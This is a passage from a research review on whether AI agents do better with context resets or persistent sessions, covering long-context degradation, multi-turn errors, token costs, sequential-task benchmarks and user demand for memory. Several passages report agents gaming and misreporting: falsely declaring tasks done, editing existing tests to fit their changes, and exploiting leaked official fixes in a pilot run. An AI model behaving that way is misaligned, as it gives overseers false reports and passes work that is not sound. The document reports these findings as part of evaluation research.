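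Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that closely resembles a context reset with a handoff. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then solves the problem with only that copy in its context, so the remedy depends on the model copying the right facts. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test.

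Long inputs still cause problems for models released in 2026. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three became less accurate as the input grew, and they still made least use of evidence in the middle of the input. On one benchmark, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000, although the longer examples may also have been harder.

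The strongest models seem to handle long inputs well when the task is easy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several did well until the researchers made the tasks harder, and then their performance collapsed. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on logic problems up to 16 reasoning steps deep and declined at 20–22, while Claude Opus 4.7 declined sharply between 14 and 16. All the problems fitted easily into the context window, but the longer ones were also harder, so length may not be the main cause of the decline.

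### Similar but irrelevant material

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how much the content of surrounding text matters. Chroma develops retrieval software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need less text. Its researchers hid one sentence in a long collection of essays or research papers and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered. In one case, the sentence said that the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week.

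They then added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as the best advice from a professor or the worst advice from the classmate. One such distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased with the length of the prompt. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models tended to respond that they could not find one. The position of the hidden sentence made no noticeable difference in this test, so whether models do worse with information in the middle of a prompt depends on the task.

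In a second experiment, which is closer to an agent with a long history, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past chats, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher on both versions, but still did better with the short one. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history did not contain the dates, although it did.

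In that experiment, people who already knew the question selected the 300 tokens. A handoff is written before it is clear what the next session will need, so the gap is the most that a fresh start could gain from removing clutter.

After a month in the company's repository, an agent's history would be full of distractors, such as several old versions of the same file and error messages from bugs that no longer exist. The models Chroma tested date from mid-2025, so newer ones may be less affected by distractors.

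### Early guesses in a conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a model learns the details of a task gradually. They started with 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

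Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction also changed its wording, but this explains little of the drop. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction.

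Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations for each instruction and found that the models lost more reliability than ability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. In conversations that went wrong, the model often proposed a complete solution too early, guessed the missing details, and kept building on that solution after the user supplied the real ones. Two models that reason at length before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

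The researchers added a final message that repeated all the pieces to see whether a reminder would help. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---:|
| The original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them repeated | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower with the reminder than with the single message. Both gave it the same information, but the reminder left the earlier conversation in context. The scoring favoured the reminder version, since a correct answer at any earlier point also counted as a success. This is the clearest evidence here that erasing a conversation can be better than correcting it. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to take the result into a new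 conversation.

The loss disappears when each message can be handled separately. In a translation task where every message added two sentences, GPT-4o did as well as when it received the whole document. Unrelated bug fixes are more like this task, but spending an afternoon revising one feature is more like the snowball problem, because each correction may change the whole solution.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants. A consolidated instruction should help whichever explanation is right, because it leaves less to misread.

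The problem has shrunk for some models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined models that answer by searching documents, and found that most were still less accurate and less reliable over several messages. At least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and with some search methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a split instruction as they would to a complete one. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The paper reports that even frontier models still had the problem in May 2026, but these results suggest that developers could train most of it away.

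### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's history also contains its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured their effect with a simple task. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

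The researchers then rewrote each model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after an error-free history had to come from length, and any further loss as they inserted more wrong answers had to come from the errors. Both reduced the smaller models' accuracy. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect after an error-free history but did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely next words tends to follow errors with more errors.

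Over a long task, a small loss of accuracy per step has a large effect. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects an error. The number of steps after which its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 98%, it is about 34.

Earlier mistakes did not seem to affect models that reason before each answer. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain this. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped a model without this mode, but only because it needed just the latest total to continue.

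In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models are not generally immune. They showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table averages the results over four sets of hard competition maths problems.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt in context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
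| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Telling the open models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their performance. On number puzzles, their new solutions were still structured like the wrong one. The attempts came from the three open models that had done best on each set of problems, so a model was usually shown another model's mistake rather than its own, and this was not strictly self-conditioning. The attempts also contained full arguments, whereas Sinha and colleagues inserted only wrong totals, which may explain why Qwen3-32B resisted the totals but not the arguments. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the effect was only two or three points, and each set had just 10 to 21 problems.

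Working agents show similar patterns. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and made a rough estimate that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research in which coding agents reread files and repeated failed commands more often as conversations grew longer. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies the same habit in small models, cites a statistical model of repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which treating the attempts as independent overestimated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 points.

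But a record of mistakes can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. The agent could be reusing a repair that worked, and clearing the context to remove the mistake would also remove the repair. However, the same pattern would appear if some types of error are easier to fix, which may be the case.

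### What 100 turns cost

A long history also makes every turn require more computation. A model relates each token to the others in the context, so n tokens create n² pairs, as Anthropic points out. Doubling the text quadruples the pairs. A history of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion pairs, while two separate histories of 50,000 tokens have 5 billion in total.

The user pays for the length too, because the harness resends the history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, one continuous session of 100 turns sends

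1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Suppose the harness resets the context after turn 50 and passes on a 2,000-token handoff. Each half sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens. The handoff adds 2,000 tokens to each of the last 50 turns, or 100,000 in all. The last row of the table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones.

| | One session | Reset after turn 50 |
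|---|---:|---:|
| Longest prompt | 100,000 tokens | 52,000 tokens |
| Tokens sent | 5,050,000 | 2,650,000 |
| Cost, in full-price tokens | 595,000 | about 357,000 |

The reset cuts the tokens sent by 48% and the input cost by 40%. It would still reduce the tokens sent if the new session needed up to 34 extra turns to recover the information from the old one. The calculation excludes the model's output, the cost of writing the handoff and the fixed instructions in every prompt. Compaction at the same point would save about as much.

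### When a fresh start works better

A fresh start is likely to help when the next step needs only a little information that someone can write down, and the rest of the history is long, cluttered or wrong. Suppose the repository agent has spent 60 turns on a failing test and tried five fixes, all based on the false belief that the database was at fault. The next session needs the test's name, the evidence that the database works and a list of the failed fixes, which fit into a few hundred tokens. The remaining tens of thousands of tokens are mostly arguments for the wrong theory.

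A harness can apply the same principle within a task. Anthropic describes systems in which a main agent gives part of the work to a subagent with a clean context. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens to explore, but it returns a summary of 1,000–2,000 tokens, which keeps the dead ends out of the main agent's context.

Continuing the session makes more sense when the useful information is scattered through the history or hard to put into words, such as an afternoon's small corrections to a design. Resets also help less when a model reasons well and makes few mistakes, and newer models need them less to avoid wrapping up early near the context limit. The controlled experiments mostly tested history within a single task, but *No Reset* (2026), covered in the next section, runs ordinary tasks one after another in the same session.

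A clean history can even do harm if the mistake it leaves out still exists outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents at 319 points in planning tasks, each after the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same points with different versions of the history. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, the models got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. When the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length.

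Both edits revealed the correct value, so its presence alone does not explain the results. The rewritten history may have suggested that nothing was left to fix, or the models may have given the note more weight because it came as a user's message. A handoff could easily contain the same kind of false record, because agents often report that they have finished when they haven't. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their examples, agents declared 1,074 tasks done, but in 393 of them a wrong value was still in place and the agent's own record confirmed that it had been saved. A session that starts without any earlier context gets no false assurance, but it also has no particular reason to look for the error. A handoff should therefore list known mistakes that still need fixing and the results the agent has actually checked.

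## What happens when ordinary tasks are run without a reset between them?

If a company leaves its agent's session open from one bug report to the next, the agent has less to relearn but works with an ever longer history. In *No Reset* (November 30, 2026), researchers at Meta measured the combined effect by giving agents the same tasks in fresh and persistent sessions. Each task in the fresh condition started with an empty history and home folder. In persistent sessions, the agent worked through up to 40 tasks in a row and kept its conversation and home folder throughout.

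The researchers took the tasks and the automatic grading from two existing benchmarks. An agent doesn't need to have seen the other tasks to solve any one of them, whereas Asawa and colleagues designed theirs to reward learning. The comparison therefore shows how keeping context between tasks affects ordinary work.

### The same tasks in fresh and persistent sessions

The coding tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real GitHub issues. The researchers arranged 420 of them into 11 sequences, one per repository, in the order of each project's history. Before each task, the harness restored the code to that issue's starting point and notified the agent. This removed the agent's earlier edits from the repository but kept the conversation in which it had made them.

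GAIA2, the other benchmark, tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, contacts and a calendar. The researchers used 160 search tasks and 95 execution tasks, arranged in 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. They left out another 65 execution tasks because they could not fit them into a sequence without one task interfering with another. Changes to the phone, including the agent's mistakes, carried over from one task to the next.

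Three models attempted each coding task three times and each phone task five times in both fresh and persistent sessions. They had a 200,000-token context window with automatic compaction. The table shows average success rates, first for fresh sessions and then for persistent ones.

| Model | Phone search | Phone execution | SWE-Bench Pro | Average change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% | −1.7 points |
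| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% | −5.9 points |

Without a reset, none of the changes for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 was statistically significant, but DeepSeek's losses in phone search and coding were. Resetting between tasks therefore did not measurably reduce success for any of the three models, and it raised DeepSeek's success by about six points.

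Persistence also made the agents less consistent. The share of tasks that a model solved in every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the coding tasks in all three fresh attempts but only 36.9% in all three persistent ones, although its average success rate hardly changed and the share it solved at least once stayed at 60.2%. One likely reason is that each persistent run builds up a different history, which adds a source of variation that fresh sessions don't have.

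### Less work, but not necessarily a lower bill

All three models did less work per task in persistent sessions, writing 20–60% fewer output tokens and making 26–51% fewer calls. On SWE-Bench Pro, they inspected 24–32% fewer files and started editing sooner. In the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was close to full, so a lack of space doesn't fully explain it.

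Without a reset, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 skipped much of the exploration they did in fresh sessions and lost no accuracy, so that exploration seems to have been relearning. They produced less output, but persistent sessions aren't necessarily cheaper, because the harness resends a longer history with every call. *No Reset* does not report total costs, but a rough calculation shows how they could rise.

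GPT-5.4 made 24.1 calls and wrote 31,300 output tokens per coding task in fresh sessions, compared with 17.8 calls and 25,100 output tokens in persistent ones. Persistent sessions can still cost more if their prompts are much longer. Suppose the average prompt is 30,000 tokens in a fresh session and 100,000 in a persistent one, output costs five times as much as new input, and cached input costs a tenth as much as new input. The persistent session then saves 6,200 output tokens, which are worth 31,000 tokens of new input. But it sends 1.78 million prompt tokens instead of 0.72 million, and even at the cached price, the difference costs as much as 106,000 tokens of new input. Reading fewer files is unlikely to make up the remaining 75,000. DeepSeek v4 Pro made half as many calls in persistent sessions, so under the same assumptions, the two kinds of session would cost about the same.

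*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured total tokens directly. Agents worked through a coding task in stages, either without interruption or with stages of four other unfinished tasks in between. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the stages after the first interruption took 49 calls, about as many as the whole uninterrupted task, but used 76% more tokens. Across seven models, these later stages used 1.4 to 2.95 times as many tokens as the whole uninterrupted task. The count excludes the agent's work on the other tasks but includes rereading the record of that work.

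### Shortcuts that outlive their task

In the phone tasks, agents often wrote small Python programs to process data and left them in the home folder. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Agents reused it in later tasks. On a phone with 200 contacts, it would silently miss 70.

The researchers examined 1,574 persistent runs in which a script fetched records page by page. The agent succeeded in 77.2% of runs where the script stopped at a fixed limit and in 86.7% of runs where it checked that it had retrieved everything.

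This comparison is observational and pools all the models and tasks, so the scripts with fixed limits may have come more often from weaker models or harder tasks. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, because an agent can write a careless script for a single task. Persistence adds the risk that one careless script affects many tasks. Emptying the home folder in a reset would remove the script, but clearing only the conversation would leave it in place, and the agent would know even less about the script's limits in the next session.

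In persistent sessions, DeepSeek v4 Pro instead made broad changes early and then often edited the project's existing tests to fit them, 542 times compared with 56 in fresh sessions. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also explored less, but their accuracy held up, so the harm probably came from acting on remembered knowledge without checking it.

In a pilot run that the researchers excluded from the results, a configuration error left hidden parts of the project's history readable, including the official fixes. Agents in persistent sessions discovered this during the first tasks, and by the third task their success rate was 100%. Agents in fresh sessions never used the exploit, which the researchers attribute to each reset erasing what the agent had found out. This case shows a cheat spreading from task to task more clearly than Gemini's "semantic mocking" does, and nobody had asked these agents to write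 down lessons.

### Larger and smaller context windows

To test whether the harness was losing important details when it summarized long sessions, the researchers repeated the coding sequences with a window of one million tokens. The history grew to about 900,000 tokens, and every model did worse than with the smaller window, so long-context degradation evidently did more harm than the summaries had. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 points and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points.

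With a small window of 32,000 tokens, the harness had to summarize often in the phone tasks, even within a single task, and success in fresh sessions fell by 2–12 points. Two of the three models wrote more output in persistent sessions than in fresh ones because they had to regenerate information that the summaries had dropped. On search tasks with the same window, however, Opus 4.6 did 5.6 points better in persistent sessions than in fresh ones.

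In the ordinary 200,000-token runs, the harness typically summarized the agent's history seven times over a repository's sequence of tasks, losing some detail each time. DeepSeek wrote 29% as much output as it did in fresh sessions in the two tasks just before a summary, and 46% as much in the two tasks just after. The figure rose from 50% to 60% for Opus 4.6 and from 78% to 94% for GPT-5.4. Success rates did not change measurably. Losing detail therefore made the agents do more work, though the summary still left them with more of their history than a complete reset would have.

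### Training a model to work without resets

Developers usually train agents on one task at a time with a fresh context, so the models get little practice working with other tasks already in their context. The Meta researchers tried to provide that practice with a method they call Seq-RL, which uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They used Seq-RL to train Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on new phone tasks similar to those in GAIA2.

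First, the untrained model worked through a series of tasks until it had accumulated more than about 100,000 tokens of history. Only about a quarter of those tasks succeeded, so the history contained many mistakes. The researchers saved that point and had the model continue from it eight separate times, attempting the next six tasks without a reset. The reward for each task except the last was

R = 0.85 × (result of this task) + 0.15 × (average result of the later tasks)

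The second term rewards the model for leaving its context and files in a state that helps with later work. The reward for the last task depended only on that task's result.

The researchers compared Seq-RL with three simpler training methods on the same 9,600 tasks. The table shows success on SWE-Bench Pro, although none of the training involved software engineering.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Persistent sessions | Difference |
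|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 points |
| Single tasks with a fresh context | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 points |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 points |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 points |
| Seq-RL, six tasks after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 points |

Training on single tasks with a fresh context did not help the model in persistent sessions. Seq-RL, which trains on sequences of six tasks, reduced the loss to 6.0 points, but training on single tasks after a long history did almost as well. Seq-RL's added benefit was mainly efficiency, since the model trained with it wrote 21–41% less output than the one trained on single tasks after a long history. Seq-RL also restored some of the model's caution, raising the average number of turns it spent on testing in persistent coding sessions from 1.1 to 2.7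 per task.

The effect of a reset therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Before Seq-RL, resetting Muse Glimmer between coding tasks raised its success rate by 20 points. After Seq-RL, resetting raised it by only six. The company would have to weigh that gain against the extra work of relearning, because the trained model wrote more than twice as much output in fresh sessions as in persistent ones. In the phone tasks, the difference in success rate shrank to 0.3 and 0.9 points. On MemoryArena, whose tasks depend on earlier sessions, Seq-RL raised success on chains of physics problems from 35% to 55%. As a model gets better at using its history on such tasks, deleting that history lowers its performance more.

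On coding tasks, however, the trained model still succeeded more often in fresh sessions than in persistent ones. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and Seq-RL took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for ordinary single-task training. Developers can also train a model to work across resets, as Luo and colleagues did with note-taking, so that discarding its context does less harm.

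### Sequences of other kinds

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also combined existing tasks into longer workloads. Each of its 347 chains has two to four desktop tasks, such as editing a document and then a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5, the best of the four models tested, completed 15% of the chains when it received all the tasks in one prompt and 31% when it received them one at a time.

*ChainWorld* shows one way that long sessions fail. When tasks arrived one at a time, in 15% of the failures that the researchers examined, the agent took at most one action on a later task and then declared it done. With a single prompt, the figure was 1%. Both versions ran in one continuous session, so the paper doesn't show whether a reset between tasks would have helped. Each model attempted each version of a chain only once.

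Some losses in a busy session come from scheduling rather than from the history. In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent new tasks while it was still working on others. Success on heavy workloads was 13–23 points lower than when each task ran alone. Much of the loss came from tasks that the agent never started, did not finish in time or completed only after exceeding the memory limit. Clearing the context would not directly fix these problems.

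The tasks in *No Reset* are also independent of one another, which favours resets. But carrying the history of earlier fixes helped only marginally even on the connected bug fixes in *ChainSWE* (2026), the benchmark used in the CoReMem experiments. Summarizing that history did worse. Persistence helped more in Guan, Wang and colleagues' *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), where agents worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. Working in sequence improved scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks with valid output in both conditions. The agents received feedback after every task, and the researchers had ordered the tasks so that skills from earlier ones would be useful later. An agent whose users correct it regularly may be closer to this situation than to *No Reset*.

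### Newer models

The successors to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can still lose track of tasks in a shared session. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, switching between unfinished tasks lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 53.5% to 41.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 52.5% to 38.0%. The average loss across seven models was 11.5 percentage points. Switching between unfinished tasks is harder than the sequences in *No Reset*, where the agent finishes one task before it starts the next.

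Nearly all of the loss disappeared when a program showed the model only the history relevant to the current task and a short summary of its progress. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score in the interrupted sessions rose from 31.5% to 47.0%, about the same as its 46.5% without interruptions. A company could probably get much of this benefit by giving each unfinished task its own session, which would also keep one task's conclusions out of the others.

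*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case with an even newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. After eight hours on one large programming task, the agent continued in the same session and made 55 comparisons with a reference program over the next hour. Of these, 52 concerned syntax highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests did. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many more features and passed additional tests within half an hour, while the old session gained none. This was a single case, and on two other tasks the old session kept making progress.

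*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what newer models lose through a reset. Five agents worked on series of three to five related machine learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each task. In the persistent condition, the agents kept their conversation, code and results from one task to the next. The researchers scored solutions from 0 to 100.

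A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the persistent agents' best solutions scored an average of 24.0 points higher. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Much of the early lead came from producing a valid solution sooner, because an agent scored zero until it had one. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with persistence.

The effect on the solution that each agent finally submitted depended on the model:

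| Model | Change in final score with persistence |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 |

Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs per series, so the small differences mean little. Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly produced better final results when it kept its history. For the other models, a reset mostly slowed the start of each task. That delay matters far more when someone is waiting for an answer than when the agent can work overnight.

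## Do users want assistants that remember them?

The seller of an agent that forgets will lose customers over it only if people notice the forgetting and mind it. Controlled experiments are the best evidence, because researchers can give two groups the same assistant and change only its memory. People's memory settings are weaker evidence, since many people may never have looked at them. Companies rarely sell memory separately, so spending and sign-ups, normally a good guide to demand, are less useful here. People's stated preferences are the weakest evidence, partly because most of them come from interviews with small groups.

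### Experiments that vary an assistant's memory

In the largest experiment, people noticed that a chatbot remembered them but did not like it any better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomised whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it could see those chats and 33.0 when it couldn't. Memory had no measurable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health.

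The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects. Kirk and colleagues also varied how much the model used relationship-building behaviour, such as humour and simulated emotion. People found the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones, with a margin of error of about two points, and the researchers would almost certainly have detected a benefit that large from memory. They suggest that warmth may create an illusion of being remembered, because even people whose chatbot had no memory thought the warmer versions were more personalized. Memory did shift participants slightly, by about three points, towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

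Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained similar results in *Tailored to you* (2026). They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day for five days. The model kept nothing between sessions for one group, received a summary of all earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a questionnaire for the third. Participants in all three groups found the model more useful and competent as the days passed, and felt closer to it. Neither kind of personalization made a significant difference to these ratings. About 10% of the people who started the study dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence about customer loyalty because the researchers paid participants $20 an hour.

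Memory may have affected behaviour in ways the ratings didn't show. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the model remembered earlier conversations. In a final task, people using that model also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. These findings were exploratory. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the model's advice. The model with memory had nothing to remember at that point, so its different instructions may have been the cause.

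Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a new topic every day, such as personal boundaries or ways of showing affection, so people probably had little need to repeat themselves. Repetition is the main burden that memory is supposed to remove.

In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 users kept a diary for four months by talking to a chatbot about topics they chose. In every session, the model received at least a summary of earlier conversations, and the researchers randomly varied how much more it received. The table compares the smallest and largest amounts. The satisfaction figures come from the 29 users whose ratings the researchers considered usable.

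| | Summary only | Summary and all earlier messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers to benchmark questions about past conversations | 19.7% | 70.1% |
| Satisfaction, in standard deviations from each user's own average | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Input tokens per session, relative to summary only | 1 | 22 |
| Average response time | 1.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The full history made the model much better at recalling facts, but users were no more satisfied. Since every session included a summary, the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that forgot everything. It does suggest that users gain little from memory beyond a short summary.

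Only about 3.5% of sessions contained explicit references to earlier conversations. Usually the user repeated something they had already told Luke, or Luke brought up an earlier topic. In 48 sessions where a user referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the model's reply drew on the right memory. The model often failed to do this. When one user planned to relax with music that Luke had recommended, the model replied with general good wishes and mentioned none of the artists, although it could name them when asked directly.

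These figures may explain why memory has so little effect on average ratings. Even if remembering caused the whole difference of 0.56, that effect in 3.5% of sessions would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for any of these experiments to detect reliably. An assistant without memory could therefore get nearly the same average rating and still frustrate people the few times they expect it to remember.

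One experiment found that people used a personalized assistant more than a static one. In *MindfulAgents* (2026), people with a personalized meditation guide completed an average of 0.94 sessions a day during two weeks of free practice, compared with 0.40 for people with a static guide. But the study compared two whole systems, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from memory.

### What people do with memory settings

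The number of memories an assistant has stored is a poor measure of how much users want memory, because the software creates most of them without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly requested 4.64% of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) reports almost the same share for 2,050 memories from 80 users. But the low number of requests doesn't show that users are indifferent, since they have little reason to ask for something that happens automatically.

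It would be more informative to know how many people turn memory off. ChatGPT users can do so in the settings, or open a Temporary Chat for one conversation without memory, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT’s memory can now reference all past conversations*. Published figures on how many people do either are hard to find. They would need careful interpretation, because someone who values memory may still use a Temporary Chat for an embarrassing question.

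For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, a study of how personalization changes a model's responses, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users about their chatbot's memory, but did not report the answers. The ChatGPT version asked whether participants had known about the feature and then, "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?" At the end, participants could request instructions for turning personalization off or say that they preferred to keep it on. Half of the people who began the survey did not finish, in some cases because they were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account, so the answers might overstate support for memory.

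Workplaces could provide better evidence. In an organization, an administrator has to enable GitHub's Copilot Memory before developers can use it. The share of administrators who enable it would reflect deliberate decisions, though some would be based on privacy rather than usefulness.

Companies have also built tools for moving memories from one assistant to another. Google launched one for Gemini in March 2026. The user copies a prompt into their old assistant, then pastes the resulting summary of its memories into Gemini (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable Synthesis of You*). Google presumably expects people to dislike starting again with an assistant that has no memories of them. Figures on how many new users import their memories would show whether Google is right.

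### What people pay for and sign up for

Subscriptions are weak evidence of demand for memory because the leading assistants include some memory for free. ChatGPT's free tier had it in mid-2025, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, found that Claude's memory was on by default for free users too, but that searching old chats required a paid plan. ChatGPT allowed paying users 5,000 characters of standing instructions and free users 1,500. People who upgrade also get many other features, so their payments don't show how much they value any one of these.

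In a YouGov poll cited in EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*, 71% of US adults said they would not pay extra for AI assistant features. The published result covers these features in general, not memory specifically.

Personal agents that keep working for someone over days or weeks have attracted many users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Within a month and a half of its September launch, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

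Fewer people use Muse regularly than have created one. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily. That would be about 2.5 million people.

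OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, at first only for subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, and extended them to the $20 plan on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Forlini gives no user numbers. OpenAI had held back the wider release because Dots needed so much computing power, so early uptake would partly have reflected limited supply. Subscribers to the cheaper plan pay nothing extra for Dots (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*), which means that future user numbers won't measure what people would pay for them.

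OpenClaw, an open-source agent application, also depends on persistent memory. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) uses OpenClaw as a case study of how software creates an impression of continuity by placing summaries of earlier interactions in the context window.

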